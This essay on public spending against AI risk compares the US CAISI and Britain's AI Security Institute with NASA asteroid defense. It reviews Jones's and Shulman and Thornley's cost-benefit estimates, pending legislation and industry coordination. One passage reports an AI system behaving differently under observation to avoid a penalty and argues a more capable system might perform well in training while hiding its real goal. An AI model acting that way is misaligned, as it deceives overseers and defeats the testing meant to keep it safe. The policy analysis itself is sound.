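The first three resemble the asteroid survey. They cost a government little, don't stop anyone from doing business, and even have industry support. Britain's technology trade body, techUK, had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute before the October 2026 budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

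Companies have practical reasons to like public testing, because the British institute finds weaknesses in their models that they can fix before release, and taxpayers pay the testers' salaries. But their support can also make a public body depend on them, a problem NASA did not have in planetary defense because no company produces asteroids. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are giving it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

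Studying AI also removes less of the risk than studying asteroids does. Astronomers can rule out an impact from an asteroid for a century, and a cheap search removed most of the asteroid risk. Cheap tests of AI may only show which expensive remedy is needed, and a model that passes a test may still be dangerous. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a case in which an AI system behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. They argue that a much more capable system could have reason to perform well in training and conceal its real goal.

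Legislators were cautious in the draft US bill on auditors, the Great American AI Act. It would require companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The draft would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, so it has almost no chance of passing as a whole in the current Congress. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have tried to pass parts of it separately.

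### What governments spend

The main US office for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports.

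| Body | Recent funding |
|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | About $15 million in 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | Almost six times as much as CAISI, or just under $90 million if that comparison includes the loan |
| NASA planetary defense | About $340 million in 2026, of which $300 million is for the NEO Surveyor telescope |

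The figures for the two AI institutes come from Transformer. NASA's total is about 23 times CAISI's, but most of it pays for one space telescope, while a testing institute mainly needs staff and computers. The rest of planetary defense gets about $40 million, less than the British institute gets. The table leaves out related AI research. Congress set aside at least $55 million in 2026 for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, and the National Science Foundation announced $20 million in AI safety grants in 2023.

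Congress gave at least one office, CAISI, the same $10 million as in each of the two previous years, although Chevalier had described the government in September 2025 as cutting its spending on AI risk.

Britain left the asteroid search almost entirely to the United States, but it spends far more than the United States on testing AI models, even though American companies build nearly all of them. The British government promised its AI testing institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and added £120 million in October 2026. HM Treasury doesn't say what period the new money covers, so the annual increase is unclear.

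The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents may have helped secure the British increase. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to worries about them, and the new incident unit (described in Professional Security's *Budget comments*, 2026) responds directly to such incidents. However, the £240 million came a year before the attack. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but the British government announced its plans just two days later, so this scare came too late to explain much.

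### Another $20 million bill

In June 2026 the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, the same amount, before inflation, that Rohrabacher proposed for the asteroid search in 2005. The committee had approved Rohrabacher's bill too, and neither met significant opposition there. Like Rohrabacher's bill, which imposed no duties on private companies, Obernolte's would mostly let an agency continue and expand its existing work.

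Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the office would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops new bills from exceeding a limit set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for CAISI.

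In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, partly because companies pay far more than the government for the experts it needs. The committee had approved the bill a month earlier, so the attack didn't prompt the bill, but it gave supporters a new argument.

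An authorization can bring little money, as the asteroid search shows. Congress removed the $20 million from the Brown Act before passing it, and NASA's asteroid budget stayed near $4 million for years. By mid-November 2026, Congress hadn't settled the 2027 budget and was funding the government through a temporary law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

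An earlier bill to put the office into law also had support from both parties but failed. A Senate committee approved it by voice vote in 2024, and four senators, two from each party, introduced a new version in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

### Jones's calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a country should give up to improve its chance of survival. He starts with Covid-19. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. His main inputs are:

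- **Risk:** a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, arising once, ten years from now.
- **Removable share:** money can remove at most half of that risk.
- **Effectiveness:** spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part.
- **Value of a life:** $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. This falls to $7.5 million by the time the risk arises, because the average American has ten fewer years left to live.
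- **Future generations:** they count for nothing.

If a country spends a share $s$ of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

$$\delta(s) = 0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 0.5^{10s}$$

Money can't remove the first half per cent. Spending 10% of GDP a year for a decade adds up to one year's GDP, which halves the second part.

Jones concludes that the best share of GDP to spend each year is 15.8%, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, that is nearly $5 trillion. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If the country also cares about as many future people as are alive today, it rises to 29.5%.

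Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones concludes more cautiously that spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), is usually justified.

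The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with his inputs. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The first dollars would do slightly better than the average, but each would still buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend on those inputs would be nothing.

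The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the model, which expresses spending as a share of income over a ten-year period but the value of a life in single years of consumption. This makes safety spending look about ten times as good a bargain as it is. According to Gilson, Jones was still citing the average of about 8% in January 2026.

The calculation can still support spending despite this problem, but only with a larger risk or a cheaper remedy. If the risk is 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, the corrected arithmetic again gives about 16% of GDP. If the risk is 1% but spending is ten times as effective, it gives only about 2%, because a much smaller sum removes most of the risk that spending can remove. Asteroid researchers had figures for both the hazard and what a telescope would do about it, whereas Jones had to assume both.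 He acknowledges this by testing such a wide range of values.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal. They want the US government to apply its usual cost-benefit rules to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, without giving special weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and their argument goes as follows:

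1. Using estimates by Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade.
2. A package of precautions would lower the chance over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. Lowering its probability by that amount would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
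4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

The package is expected to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it would save would go to Americans already alive, which makes it worthwhile even for a voter who cares only about the present generation.

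The second step is the weakest. To support it, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This may be right, but it is a judgement about unproven measures. They also assume that spending reduces risk much more than it does in Jones's model, where $400 billion would reduce the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of their figure.

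AI accounts for very little of the cost of the spending Shulman and Thornley propose. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety research and work on how to govern AI, and most of the rest is for protection against pandemics. By their method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. An official who doubted nearly all of the chapter's numbers could still think the AI spending worthwhile.

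They don't extend this to every way of reducing the risk. They think some policies would burden people too much, such as paying researchers large salaries to stop working on dangerous technologies, and that a democratic government that tried to adopt a programme of such measures would lose the support of most citizens. But they expect people to accept a programme based on cost-benefit analysis, because people would rarely have to pay much more for the protection than it is worth to them.

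### Would governments spend that much?

Responding to Jones, Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk but doubts whether governments will. By her rough estimate, American spending on asteroids implied a value per life of about a tenth of the usual benchmark, even though the public strongly supports asteroid monitoring. Total spending is easier to compare. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP is about 900 times what the United States spends on planetary defense and about 13 times NASA's entire budget.

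Chevalier gives several reasons to expect less spending than Jones's benchmarks imply. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe also protects countries that paid nothing. People may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or find small probabilities too hard to judge to demand action.

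The remedy for AI risk is also less clear. Chevalier expects that a space agency with years of warning may eventually be able to deflect an asteroid almost every time, and DART was a step towards that. Nobody can yet say which research would make a very capable AI system safe, how much of it would be enough, or how to test the result on a system that doesn't exist.

She then distinguishes free-riding from racing. If rich countries pay for research on controlling AI, other countries can use the results for free. That may lead to too little research, but one country's funding can still help everyone, as US funding did with asteroids. If a country restricts its own AI companies, other countries may take more risks to get ahead, especially poorer ones that need the economic growth more. Restraint requires every country to take part, as eradicating smallpox did.

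### Nobody sells asteroids

Congress could order a search for asteroids without hurting anyone's business. The companies that create AI risk also create jobs, tax revenue and products that people want. They know more about their systems than officials do, and they have money to spend on lobbying. A legislator who votes to restrict them has to justify causing a definite loss now to prevent a later disaster that might not happen anyway.

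The US government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict an AI company despite the industry's influence, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer describes the Mythos and Fable decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including several business leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and companies' influence helped make the restriction temporary.

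Some AI company leaders say they want to slow down. Gilson reports that Jones thinks they don't because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that stops alone falls behind, and one that believes it is more careful than its rivals can even see racing as the responsible choice. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research. The tax would apply to every company within its reach, but chip buyers would probably fight it.

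In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. This is what the prisoner's dilemma would predict, since a company can admit evaluators on its own without giving up much, while coordination requires other companies to take part.

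### How binding are the new rules?

The binding agreements are narrower or slower than the voluntary ones. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company could ignore the accord without breaking any law. The accord includes some of the same measures as the draft bill on auditors, and the companies' willingness to sign it suggests that they object less to audits than to losing control over them.

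The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power was due to take effect in August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Governments can also weaken rules made by others. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to override state AI laws, and as of March 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law to replace them.

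The same pattern held for asteroids, where governments agreed easily on searching and warning but left the legal questions about deflection unresolved. Governments can postpone deflection until astronomers find an asteroid on course for Earth, but they may not get comparable notice of a dangerous AI system.

### A lead agency and a countable goal

CAISI is the nearest American equivalent to NASA's planetary defense office, but it has less authority. No law sets out its duties, and neither AI companies nor other agencies have to follow its advice. Transformer reports that CAISI's staff tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government restricted access, and that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

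The White House has also interfered with the office directly. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NASA's asteroid office was short of staff for years, but nobody had a commercial or political reason to stop it from publishing orbits.

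Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST. Some members of the science committee have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not always be receptive to warnings about risks. Kratsios prefers to keep it focused on standards, which he says will help AI spread through many industries. He is less reluctant than Weiler was when Congress wanted NASA to search for smaller asteroids, since he supports the office, but he seems to have a different job in mind for it. The AI force that Trump announced in September could make it less clear who is in charge.

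Britain's AI Security Institute is in a stronger position, though it can't regulate companies either. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and works with the country's cyber security agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute also advises allied governments and has awarded over £15 million in research grants.

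Neither institute has a goal like finding 90% of asteroids over 140 m. A government could set one, such as testing every leading model before release, and easily check whether the institute had met it. But the tests wouldn't make every model safe, and they would have to be repeated for each new release. Counting the weaknesses that testers find is a poor measure of progress, because nobody knows how many remain.

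A testing programme with no end point can still attract steady funding, as solar storm forecasting does. AI companies and security agencies already use the results of model tests, so the institutes have regular users, which the asteroid search never had. This may lead the institutes to focus more on the everyday weaknesses users want fixed and less on the rare disasters they were created to address.
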